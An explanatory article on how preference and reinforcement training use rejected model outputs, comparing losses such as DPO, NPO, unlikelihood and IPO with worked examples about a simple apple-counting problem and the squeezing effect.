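# Learning from rejected outputs in preference training: do language models trained on failures avoid them better than models trained on successes alone?

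## What is a rejected output, and how can training use it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. Developers then train it further to make it useful. In much of this later training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person, another model or a checking program judges them. The training then adjusts the model based on those judgments. The answers judged worse are called rejected outputs.

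Developers can discard rejected outputs and train on the good answers alone, or they can use both in training. Researchers disagree about how much the rejected outputs add, partly because they use them in very different ways and partly because "the model avoids its failures" can mean several things.

### Four answers to one prompt

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, illustrate their analysis with a small word problem. Alice has three apples, buys two more and gives one to a friend; how many does she have now? Suppose a model writes four answers to it, with these (invented) probabilities:

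| Answer | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 = 5, and 5 − 1 = 4. She has 4. | good | 0.20 |
| She gains 2 and loses 1, so she has 4. | good | 0.10 |
| 3 + 2 = 5. She has 5. | bad | 0.25 |
| 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. She has 6. | bad | 0.05 |

All other possible outputs share the remaining probability of 0.40. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which means a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training changes the probabilities in the right-hand column. They always sum to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

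Real answers have far smaller probabilities, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has probability 0.9, a twenty-token answer has probability 0.12 and a thousand-token answer about 10⁻⁴⁶. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probabilities of these two answers are about −2.1 and −105. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer.

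An output can be rejected because it failed a check or because a judge preferred another output, so a rejected output is not necessarily a failure. A program that compares the final number with the known solution passes or fails each answer separately. People and judge models more often compare answers with each other, which yields a preference pair consisting of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one. If a judge ranks the four answers in the order of the table, the ranking contains six pairs. In one of them, the rejected output is the second answer, which is correct but was ranked below an answer with a fuller explanation.

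Verdicts can also be wrong. Hired labellers ranked model outputs for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Programs are more consistent but cruder. A program that checks only the final number would accept "3 × 2 − 2 = 4" as a solution to Alice's problem, even though that calculation makes no sense for it.

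The simplest way to train on good answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of example text token by token. Applied to the two good answers, SFT might raise their combined probability from 0.30 to 0.70. The total probability of all other answers would then fall to 0.30, but the SFT objective doesn't specifically lower the probability of "She has 5". That answer opens with the same words as the best one, and training on the best one makes the shared opening more likely.

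Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 6,615 school science questions paired with their correct answers, then measured the probabilities it gave to answers on test questions. Correct answers became more likely, but the probability of the most plausible wrong answers hardly fell, and accuracy rose only from 60% to 66%. The test was multiple choice, so the model scored listed answers instead of writing its own, but the results give a reason to suspect that training on good examples alone does little to make plausible mistakes less likely.

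The source of the answers also matters. The data are on-policy if the current policy wrote all four answers during training, and off-policy if the answers came from a fixed dataset, an earlier version of the policy or a different model. On-policy failures are mistakes the model currently makes. An off-policy dataset may contain many mistakes that this model would almost never make, and it will lack others that the model has picked up since the data were collected.

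### What a developer can do with the bad answers

The easiest option is to discard rejected outputs. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that pass and runs SFT on those. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the general idea of rejection sampling to John von Neumann in 1951, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes the filter as a conventional step in preparing reasoning data. Rejecting the bad answers still affects training because it determines which answers remain, but the model doesn't train on their text.

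Filtering can leave few answers to hard problems. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, another small open model. About a third of the problems were hard for it. Of the 19,200 answers, 7,961 survived the filter, and only 595 of those were for hard problems, so the model would mostly have practised what it could already do. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, object to discarding answers for this reason, and *RIFT* (2026) adds that the discarded answers contain information about how the model fails.

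A developer can instead contrast the bad answers with the good ones. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns from this contrast. In the InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Training raised the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. If "She has 4" scores 1.2 and "She has 5" scores 0.3, the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer the first is 71%.

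Training then uses this score to update the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The rejected answer "She has 5" does not appear in this stage. But if the reward model has learned from that answer and many like it to score skipped steps low, then a new answer that skips a step in a problem about train tickets will also score low, and PPO will make it less likely.

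The rejected text thus shapes the policy indirectly, through the reward model. The method is attractive because the reward model can score outputs that nobody judged, but some of those scores will be wrong. To limit the effect of these mistakes, training also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, measured against the reference model, with the most weight on pairs the policy still has in the wrong order. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, with preference data training a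 reward model in RLHF but the policy itself in DPO. DPO therefore trains the policy on the rejected answer "3 + 2 = 5. She has 5.", whose log-probability has a minus sign in the objective.

DPO always pairs a bad answer with a better one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each sampled answer, can penalise a bad answer without such a pair. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, a correct answer gets +1 and a wrong one −1, and every token in the answer gets the same score. The penalty on "3 + 2 = 5. She has 5." therefore also applies to "3 + 2 = 5", which is true and also appears in the best answer. Because each answer is scored separately, Zhu and colleagues could train one model on only its wrong answers.

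GRPO, a widely used method of this family, scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. If two of four answers are right and two are wrong, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are wrong, none is better or worse than the average, so they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of a training update. Positive learning is the part that raises the probability of selected outputs, and negative learning is the part that lowers it. DPO, PPO and GRPO all contain both, while SFT on the good answers contains only positive learning, even when its examples are strictly filtered.

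The last option is to show the model its bad answers and tell it they are bad. This can be done with a warning in the prompt, or in training with a marker before each bad answer, as in the work that *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews. Training with a marker makes the bad answer more probable after the marker, and relies on the model to give that answer only when the marker is present.

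### What counts as avoiding a failure

A developer who applies one of these methods to the output "3 + 2 = 5. She has 5." might want any of at least three results.

In the narrowest sense, the policy no longer writes that output when it gets that prompt. This is easy to check by comparing the output's log-probability before and after training, but it is a weak result. The policy may now write "Alice ends up with five apples", which is the same mistake in other words, or give a different wrong answer, such as 6.

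A developer usually also wants the same kind of error to become rarer on prompts the model has not trained on. Here the error is leaving out the last step, and the test would be new problems about pencils or bus passengers where the model could make the same mistake. Somebody has to define the kind of error and then find it in new answers. An accuracy score can't do this because it doesn't show how an answer was wrong.

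The broadest result is a fall in the total error rate, counting errors that the model did not make before. A model that stops leaving out the last step but starts adding the gift to the total passes the previous test but does not improve on this one. An answer may also be marked wrong for something that has little to do with reasoning. Chaudhry ran a control that rewarded any finished answer that stated its result explicitly, whether or not it was correct. After the same training run, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3% when the model sampled its answers at random from its distribution, but fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.7%, when it always took the most likely token.

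*One Byte, One Token* (2026), a report on converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read raw bytes, describes a DPO run that reduced the failure it targeted while accuracy on maths problems fell. Before DPO, 11.9% of the model's sampled answers repeated themselves or ran on until they hit the length limit. Training on 4,460 pairs reduced this to 7.7%. Over the same training, accuracy on 300 school maths problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%, or from about 7 wrong answers to about 58, and the average output tripled in length. This was a single run, and its weights no longer exist, so nobody can find out what went wrong in the 51 extra wrong answers. The result is therefore better read as a warning about measurement than as evidence about DPO.

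### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a team trains one copy of a model on good answers and another on both good and bad answers, and the second copy does better. The team can attribute the improvement to the bad answers only if the two runs were otherwise alike, with the same prompts, chosen answers, sampling budget and number of updates. Each of these is harder to arrange than it sounds.

Two methods given the same prompts may not learn from the same ones. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same reward, so it concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and its lead over rejection-sampling fine-tuning might come from that selection. To test this, Chaudhry ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on only the 73 problems that the starting model solved sometimes but not always. It scored 2.7 points lower than with all 100 problems, a difference Chaudhry treats as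 too small to call harm. GRPO on the same 73 problems scored 10.9 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning did. Prompt selection therefore doesn't explain GRPO's lead, at least on this one synthetic task.

Fixed preference pairs make it easy to hold the chosen answers constant. Rafailov and colleagues included an early baseline that does this, "Preferred-FT", which is SFT on the chosen answers alone. For summaries of Reddit posts, Preferred-FT and DPO started from the same model. Preferred-FT barely improved on it, while GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The dialogue comparison is less controlled because DPO started from the Preferred-FT model, which had already been trained on the chosen answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a tighter design that varies the quality of the rejected answers while holding the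 chosen ones fixed, and then does the reverse.

In on-policy training, researchers can't hold the chosen answers fixed, because the two policies begin to write different things after the first update. The nearest substitute is to give both methods the same number of samples, though the timing of those samples also matters. On two of his three prompt sets, Chaudhry gave both methods 19,200 samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew all of its samples from the starting model, while GRPO drew new ones from the current policy at each of 300 steps. In a further run on the 73 problems, rejection-sampling fine-tuning worked in three rounds and took its later samples from the updated model, which closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. So fresher successes could provide nearly a third of the apparent benefit of training on failures, even with only three rounds of sampling compared with GRPO's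 300 steps.

In work on mathematics, Chen and colleagues compare their method with a version of rejection fine-tuning that resamples at every iteration. They attribute the gap between this kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning largely to the fact that the fine-tuning doesn't use wrong answers.

Matching the number of updates is difficult because the two models train on different numbers of answers. Of Alice's four answers, one model trains on the two good ones and the other on all four. If both see each answer once, the model with the failures gets twice as much training text. If both get the same amount of text, the model trained only on successes sees each good answer twice. Zhu and colleagues note that their models trained only on right or only on wrong answers had fewer samples per batch than the standard methods they were compared with. Chaudhry deliberately left updates unmatched,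 with 1,992 steps for rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the mixed problems and 300 for GRPO, arguing that learning from every sample is what the experiment tests. He also tried nine settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning on each of the three prompt sets and only one recipe for GRPO, so any advantage from tuning would have gone to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which still lost.

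## How do the loss functions lower the probability of a rejected output?

A loss function computes a single number from the model's probabilities, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that number smaller. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Many losses will lower the probability of the rejected output "3 + 2 = 5. She has 5." They differ in how strongly they keep lowering that probability as it falls, and in what, if anything, makes them stop.

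At each position in the text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a token's logit falls by 1 and the others stay the same, its odds fall by a factor of about 2.7.

### Minimising the log-probability

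SFT minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token in a good example. The most direct way to penalise a rejected token is to flip the sign and minimise log p for that token. Researchers often call this gradient ascent because it increases the loss that SFT minimises.

Flipping the sign of the loss also changes how the size of the gradient develops during training. If p is a token's probability, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − p. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes SFT limit itself, because 1 − p shrinks as p rises. On a rejected token p falls instead, so the gradient grows in size, from 0.75 at a probability of 0.25 to 0.99 at 0.01 and 0.9999 at 0.0001. The penalty on each token of a long answer is therefore strongest when that token's probability is already close to zero.

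The value of log p also has no lower limit. Every tenfold drop in a token's probability reduces the loss by another 2.3, whether the probability falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or from 1 in a trillion to 1 in ten trillion. Wang and colleagues add that the objective doesn't specify which output should become more likely in place of the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raised the log-probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, with nothing to restrain the second half. They print two of its summaries of Reddit posts. One consists of the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated dozens of times. They blamed the unconstrained penalty and left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. (They call it "unlikelihood", but its formula is the plain log p and not the loss that usually has that name.)

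Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured the damage from gradient ascent more systematically. They studied unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. They used a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. With the 1% set, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. With the 5% set, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. A developer could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

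Both experiments penalised fixed texts, which training can present repeatedly however unlikely they have become. In on-policy training, the model generates its own failures, so an answer with probability 0.01 appears about once in a hundred samples. If that answer is a single token, its average push per sample is 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 0.01. The formula is the same, but it penalises rare failures only weakly on average because the model seldom produces them.

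PPO and GRPO also use clipping to limit how far training lowers a token's probability. They compare the current policy with the version that generated the sampled answer. Once the probability of a penalised token has fallen by more than a set fraction, say 20%, that token stops contributing to the gradient until the model generates new answers. So the collapse that gradient ascent causes on a fixed dataset is weak evidence about what happens when reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers.

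### Unlikelihood, and choosing which tokens to penalise

An alternative is to change the formula so that the push itself fades. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed the loss

−log(1 − p)

to stop language models from repeating themselves. Here 1 − p is the probability that the model picks anything other than the penalised token. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero.

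The derivative of the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, which is p. At p = 0.01, the plain loss lowers the logit by 0.99 and the unlikelihood loss lowers it by 0.01 (both multiplied by the learning rate).

The difference between the two losses grows over several updates. Suppose a token starts at probability 0.25, each update lowers its logit by the size of the push, and the other logits stay fixed. After ten updates, the token's probability is about 1 in 40,000 with the plain loss and about 1 in 13 with unlikelihood.

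Welleck and colleagues always trained with ordinary likelihood as well, adding −log p for the token that actually came next and weighting the unlikelihood term by a coefficient α. The likelihood term raises the true token and pushes every other token down in proportion to its probability. With α = 1, the total push on a penalised token at p = 0.01 is therefore 0.02, half of it from the likelihood term.

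Unlikelihood does not transfer easily to whole answers, though. Its push equals the probability of the output, which is practically zero for a long answer, so developers have to apply the loss token by token. It then pushes weakly on rare tokens and strongly on the most probable ones, including those in true statements inside a wrong answer. Suppose the rejected answer is "3 + 2 = 5. She has 5." After "3 + 2 =", a competent model might give "5" a probability of 0.99. The sum is correct, but if training penalises every token of the answer, this token gets a push of 0.99, compared with 0.01 under the plain loss. Developers therefore need some way to select the tokens that should be penalised.

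*Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses written criticism to choose which tokens to penalize. Its method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), starts from a prompt, a response and a judgement that explains what is wrong with the response. The model scores the response twice, once with the real criticism in the prompt and once with a false compliment in its place. A token that is much more probable under the criticism than under the compliment is probably at fault.

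In the CUT paper's example, the response is "a former American football player" and the criticism is "Not capitalized." The token "a" has probability 0.82 under the criticism and 0.03 under the compliment, while "former" has 0.94 under both. CUT flags a token if its probability under the criticism is more than λ times its probability under the compliment. With λ = 1, CUT would also flag the marker that ends the response, which has probability 0.89 under the criticism and 0.85 under the compliment. Any λ between about 1.05 and 27 flags only "a".

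The main part of the loss then treats the two groups of tokens in opposite ways. An unflagged token gets ordinary training, −log p. A flagged token gets

−α · q^γ · log(1 − p)

where p is its probability given the prompt alone and q is its probability with the criticism added. The factor q^γ makes the penalty heavier for tokens that fit the criticism closely, and α and γ are settings the developer chooses. A second part of the loss trains the model to write the faulty response when the criticism is in the prompt, which helps it tell the two situations apart.

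If a judge complained that Alice's answer forgets the apple she gave away, CUT should lower the probability of the final "5" and raise that of "3 + 2 = 5". Reinforcement learning with a score of −1 for the whole answer would lower both. However, CUT also makes any faulty token that the comparison misses more probable, because it trains on that token as if it were correct.

In CUT's original tests, with GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA2-chat-13b beat an older OpenAI model in 81.1% of comparisons before training and 90.7% after CUT. DPO, using revised answers produced from the same judgements, reached 83.2%. The two methods differ in both data and loss, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of tokens alone.

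### How DPO weights the penalty

DPO leaves the penalty on the whole answer and takes its brake from the other half of the pair. The formula starts from the goal of RLHF, which Rafailov and colleagues write as maximising the average, over the policy's own outputs, of

r − β · log(p / p_ref)

where r is the reward, p_ref is the output's probability under the reference model and β sets the price of drifting from that model. The policy that maximises this average has a known form:

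p_opt = p_ref · exp(r / β) / Z

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the right answer, ending "She has 4", has a reference probability of 0.20 and a reward of 1.2, while the wrong answer, ending "She has 5", has a reference probability of 0.25 and a reward of 0.3. The optimal policy makes the right answer about twice as likely as the wrong one when β = 1, and about 6,500 times as likely when β = 0.1.

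Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r = β · log(p_opt / p_ref) + β · log Z

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible output. But only the difference between two rewards matters for the predicted preference, and answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy they were training in the place of the optimal one and fit it directly to the preferences. The loss for one pair is

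−log σ(β · gap)

where gap = log(p / p_ref) for the chosen answer minus log(p / p_ref) for the rejected one. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If training starts from the reference model, the gap is simply how much more the chosen answer's log-probability has risen, or how much less it has fallen, than the rejected one's. The loss has no separate term for drift. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters through the reference model.

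The gradient shows what each update does. The derivative of −log σ(t) is −σ(−t), so the chain rule gives

gradient = −w · ∇log p(chosen) + w · ∇log p(rejected)

with w = β · σ(−β · gap). The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. An update moves against the gradient, so the first term is DPO's positive learning and the second its negative learning. To study them separately, Wang and colleagues replace DPO with a pair of losses that has the same gradient, −w · log p(chosen) and w · log p(rejected), and treat w as a constant when they differentiate.

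Written this way, DPO is SFT on the chosen answer plus the plain penalty on the rejected one, with both terms multiplied by the same weight, w. This weight is the only difference between DPO and the baseline that wrote "when when when". It starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap widens.

The weight depends only on the gap, however, and a gap can widen in several ways. Take β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and compare two possible results of training on Alice's pair:

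| | Change in log p, chosen | Change in log p, rejected | Gap | Loss | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| Result A | +1 | −9 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| Result B | −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |

The probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.54 in result A but falls from 0.20 to 0.027 in result B. The loss is the same in both cases because the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 relative to the chosen answer's, and −log σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.313. A developer who watched only the loss would see it fall by more than half and could not tell whether the right answer had become more or less likely.

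The weight also falls slowly as the gap widens. With β = 0.1, it drops to a tenth of its starting value only when the gap reaches about 29, by which point the rejected answer has become about six trillion times less likely relative to the chosen one. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for the Reddit summaries, the weight falls that far at a gap of 5.9, when the rejected answer has become about 360 times less likely relative to the chosen one.

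Mao and colleagues argue that this is why DPO can fail on mathematics, where the two answers in a pair are often almost identical. In their example, one answer begins "First 3 + 5 = 8" and the other "First 3 + 5 = 7". Every token has the same probability in both until the last, where the right digit has 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The policy is already 16 times as likely to write the right digit, but the difference in log-probability is only 2.77. If the reference model found the two digits equally likely, then with β = 0.1 the weight would still be at 86% of its starting value, and DPO would keep lowering the probability of a digit that is already unlikely. A larger β would shrink the weight sooner, but on pairs with little overlap, where the difference in log-probability grows more easily, it could do so before the policy has learned the preference.

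### Fixed margins, and doing without pairs

DPO's weight never reaches zero. Two related losses set a definite finishing line instead, and Mao and colleagues put their formulas side by side with DPO's. The first is SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The contrastive part of SLiC-HF, its version for human feedback, is

max(0, δ − log p(chosen) + log p(rejected))

This loss compares the two log-probabilities directly, with no reference model. While the chosen answer leads by less than δ, the gradient has a constant weight of 1. Once the lead reaches δ, the gradient is zero. With δ = 1, training on Alice's pair would end when "She has 4" became 2.7 times as likely as "She has 5".

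IPO (identity preference optimisation) measures the gap against the reference model, as DPO does, but squares its distance from a target:

(gap − 1/(2τ))²

The corresponding weight for IPO is 2 · (1/(2τ) − gap), which is positive when the gap is below the target of 1/(2τ), zero at the target and negative above it. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. At the gap of 10 in the table above, the weight is −10, so IPO would raise the rejected answer's probability and lower the chosen answer's until the gap shrank to 5. In result B, the chosen answer is correct and has already lost 86% of its probability, and IPO would lower it further.

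A target gap limits how far the log-probabilities of the two answers move apart, but it doesn't fix the level of either one. With a target gap of 5, IPO's loss would be exactly zero if the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 50 and the rejected answer's by 55. SLiC-HF has some protection against this because its loss also includes an ordinary likelihood term that favours good text.

All three losses need pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, but developers often have only single answers marked good or bad. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) can train on these unpaired answers. Zhang and colleagues describe KTO's formulation as similar to that of their own loss, which uses only bad answers.

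### Negative preference optimisation

In unlearning, there is often no natural chosen answer because the developer knows which text the model should forget but not what it should write instead. One workaround is to use DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to give that reply to common-sense questions as well.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), deletes the chosen answer from the DPO formula and keeps the rest. The loss for one rejected output is

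(2/β) · log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

If p falls towards zero the fraction vanishes, the logarithm approaches log 1, and the loss approaches zero. Unlike log p, it has a lower bound. Its gradient is the plain penalty's gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 · p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Before training, p equals p_ref and W is 1, so NPO begins exactly as hard as gradient ascent. From then on W depends on how much rarer the output has become than it was under the reference model:

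| Fall in the output's probability | W with β = 0.1 | W with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 times rarer | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 times rarer | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 times rarer | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. A very small β therefore gives little more protection than the plain loss.

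Unlikelihood has a small gradient whenever a token is improbable, while NPO's gradient shrinks only when an output has become less probable than it was at the start of training. For a token with probability 0.01 under the reference model, the gradient on its logit at the first update has size 0.01 under unlikelihood and 0.99 under NPO. DPO's rejected term resembles NPO in this respect, since every pair has the weight β/2 at the start, however improbable the rejected answer is. This matters for off-policy data, where NPO and DPO at first give as much weight to mistakes the model would hardly ever make as to those it makes often.

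The probability of the rejected output keeps falling even though the loss has a lower bound, but it falls more and more slowly because the weight W shrinks without reaching zero. Zhang and colleagues prove how the slowdown compares with gradient ascent for a simple classifier, assuming that its training examples overlap very little. With gradient ascent, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while with NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of that number. A large language model doesn't exactly satisfy any of these assumptions, so the theorem explains the behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

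The experiments on the invented authors support this. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare each trained model with one that had never seen the deleted authors, and counted forgetting as meaningful if the test found no significant difference (a p-value above 0.05). When the model had to forget 5% of the data, only NPO and its variants passed. NPO's fading penalty avoided the collapse, but at 10% the only method that passed was NPO combined with ordinary training on the data the model was supposed to keep. Adding that positive training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts.

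Unlearning also has a different goal from learning from mistakes, because it succeeds even if the model replaces a forgotten author's birthplace with a wrong one. Replacing one wrong sum with another would not count as learning from a mistake. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts NPO to failed answers in reinforcement learning. The method is meant for checks that can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right, such as a handful of unit tests for a program. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and applies the NPO loss to those that fail.

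It then multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed. If 4 answers out of 16 pass, the 12 failures get a quarter of the usual penalty. If none pass, there is no penalty. The reasoning is that when every sampled answer is bad, lowering the probability of all of them doesn't indicate where that probability should go, and the policy may produce new failures for the next round to penalise. NPO's own weight can't prevent this because it is calculated from one output at a time.

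The table compares what data each loss needs and what restrains it. "Lower bound" refers to the value of the loss, since none of these losses sets a minimum probability for the rejected output.

| Loss | Needs pairs? | Lower bound? | What halts the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log p | no | no | nothing in the loss; on-policy sampling and clipping can restrain it |
| Unlikelihood | no | yes | the token's own probability nears zero |
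| CUT | no, but needs written judgements | yes | as for unlikelihood, and only flagged tokens get the penalty |
| DPO | yes | yes | the gap between chosen and rejected widens; the push fades but never ends |
| SLiC (contrastive part) | yes | yes | the chosen answer leads by δ; the push ends at once |
| IPO | yes | yes | the gap reaches 1/(2τ); beyond that the push reverses |
| KTO | no | yes | similar in form to NPO |
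| NPO | no | yes | the output becomes rarer than under the reference model; the push fades but never ends |

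## Where does the probability taken from a rejected output go?

All the losses described above can make a rejected output less likely, but none guarantees that a good output becomes more likely. In one of the DPO examples, the right and wrong answers both became less likely, so outputs outside the pair must have gained probability. Which outputs gain depends partly on the softmax function and partly on how the model represents the candidates internally.

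### One penalty, four tokens

Suppose a model answering Alice's problem has written "She has" and is about to choose a number. It gives "5" a probability of 0.60, "4" 0.30, "6" 0.09 and "3" 0.01. Only "4" is right. A developer penalises one of the wrong tokens with the plain loss, log p. We assume for now that training can change each token's logit separately.

Call the penalised token k and its logit z_k. The softmax function gives

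log p_k = z_k − log(sum of e^z over all tokens)

Raising z_k by a tiny amount raises the first term by that amount and the second by p_k times as much, so the derivative is 1 − p_k. The logit of any other token j appears only in the second term, so its derivative is −p_j. Minimising log p_k with step size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

z_k falls by η · (1 − p_k)

z_j rises by η · p_j, for every other token j

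The likeliest of the other tokens therefore get the largest increases. With a step size of 1, which exaggerates what a single real update would do, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | After penalising "3" | After penalising "6" | After penalising "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" (wrong) | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.439 |
| "4" (right) | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.442 |
| "6" (wrong) | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.108 |
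| "3" (wrong) | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

Penalising "3" lowers its probability by less than 0.008, yet the probability of "5" rises by 0.083. The rest of that increase comes from "4" and "6", so the right answer becomes less likely even though the developer penalised only a wrong one. The logits of "4" and "6" rose, but the logit of "5" rose more, and an answer's probability depends on its logit relative to the others.

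Penalising "5" works much better, because "4" then becomes slightly more probable than "5". But the update contains no information about which of the remaining tokens is right. If "6" had started at 0.30 and "4" at 0.09, the same penalty would have made "6" the most probable token.

A simple rule separates these cases. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. For a small step, an unpenalised token passes that test if its own probability is greater than

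S − p_k

where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. S is larger when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Here it is 0.458. With the penalty on "3", the threshold is 0.448, and only "5" exceeds it. With the penalty on "5", the threshold is below zero, so every other token gains.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, July 2024) named this the squeezing effect and proposed it as an explanation for a known problem with DPO on fixed data, where long training makes even the chosen answers less likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), restates the analysis. In a model where only the final layer learns, the penalised token always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains it. The squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few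 tokens and when the penalised token was unlikely to begin with, because the threshold S − p_k is higher in both situations and fewer tokens can gain.

The effect also compounds. If the developer penalises "3" five times in a row, again with a step size of 1, "5" ends up with a probability of 0.97 and the right answer with 0.03. Each update makes "3" rarer and the distribution more concentrated, and both changes raise the threshold for the next update. A loss whose weight fades, such as DPO's, would slow this.

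How much of this happens depends on which outputs training penalises. In on-policy training from the starting probabilities above, 86% of the model's wrong answers are "5", 13% are "6" and just over 1% are "3". Suppose each wrong answer is penalised and right answers have no effect. Averaged over many samples, the logit of "5" then falls by 0.18 per sample, the logits of "6" and "3" barely fall, and the logit of "4" rises by 0.21. Most of the penalties apply to "5", so the right answer, "4", becomes more likely even though nothing rewards it directly.

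In an off-policy dataset, how often a wrong answer appears doesn't depend on how likely the model currently is to give it. If the three wrong answers are equally common, the average penalty with a step size of 1 raises the logit of "5" by 0.27 and its probability from 0.60 to 0.62. A third of the penalties fall on "5" and lower its logit, but the other two thirds raise it by more in total.

The same reasoning applies to each token in a long answer. A model's own samples contain mostly likely tokens, but a rejected answer from a person or another model can contain many tokens that this model would almost never choose in those positions.

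### Tracking the probability during DPO

In his thesis, Ren looks for the squeezing effect in small language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. He trained them on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets of chatbot answers. For 500 of the prompts, he recorded the log-probabilities of the chosen answer, the rejected answer, several rephrasings, and sequences of scrambled words that the model never saw in training.

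After ten passes of SFT on the chosen answers, training switched to DPO. With prolonged DPO training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. Most of the other recorded answers also lost probability, much faster than under continued SFT at the same learning rate. The scrambled words fell rapidly even though they resemble neither answer in the pair, which suggests that the effect extends well beyond the penalised text.

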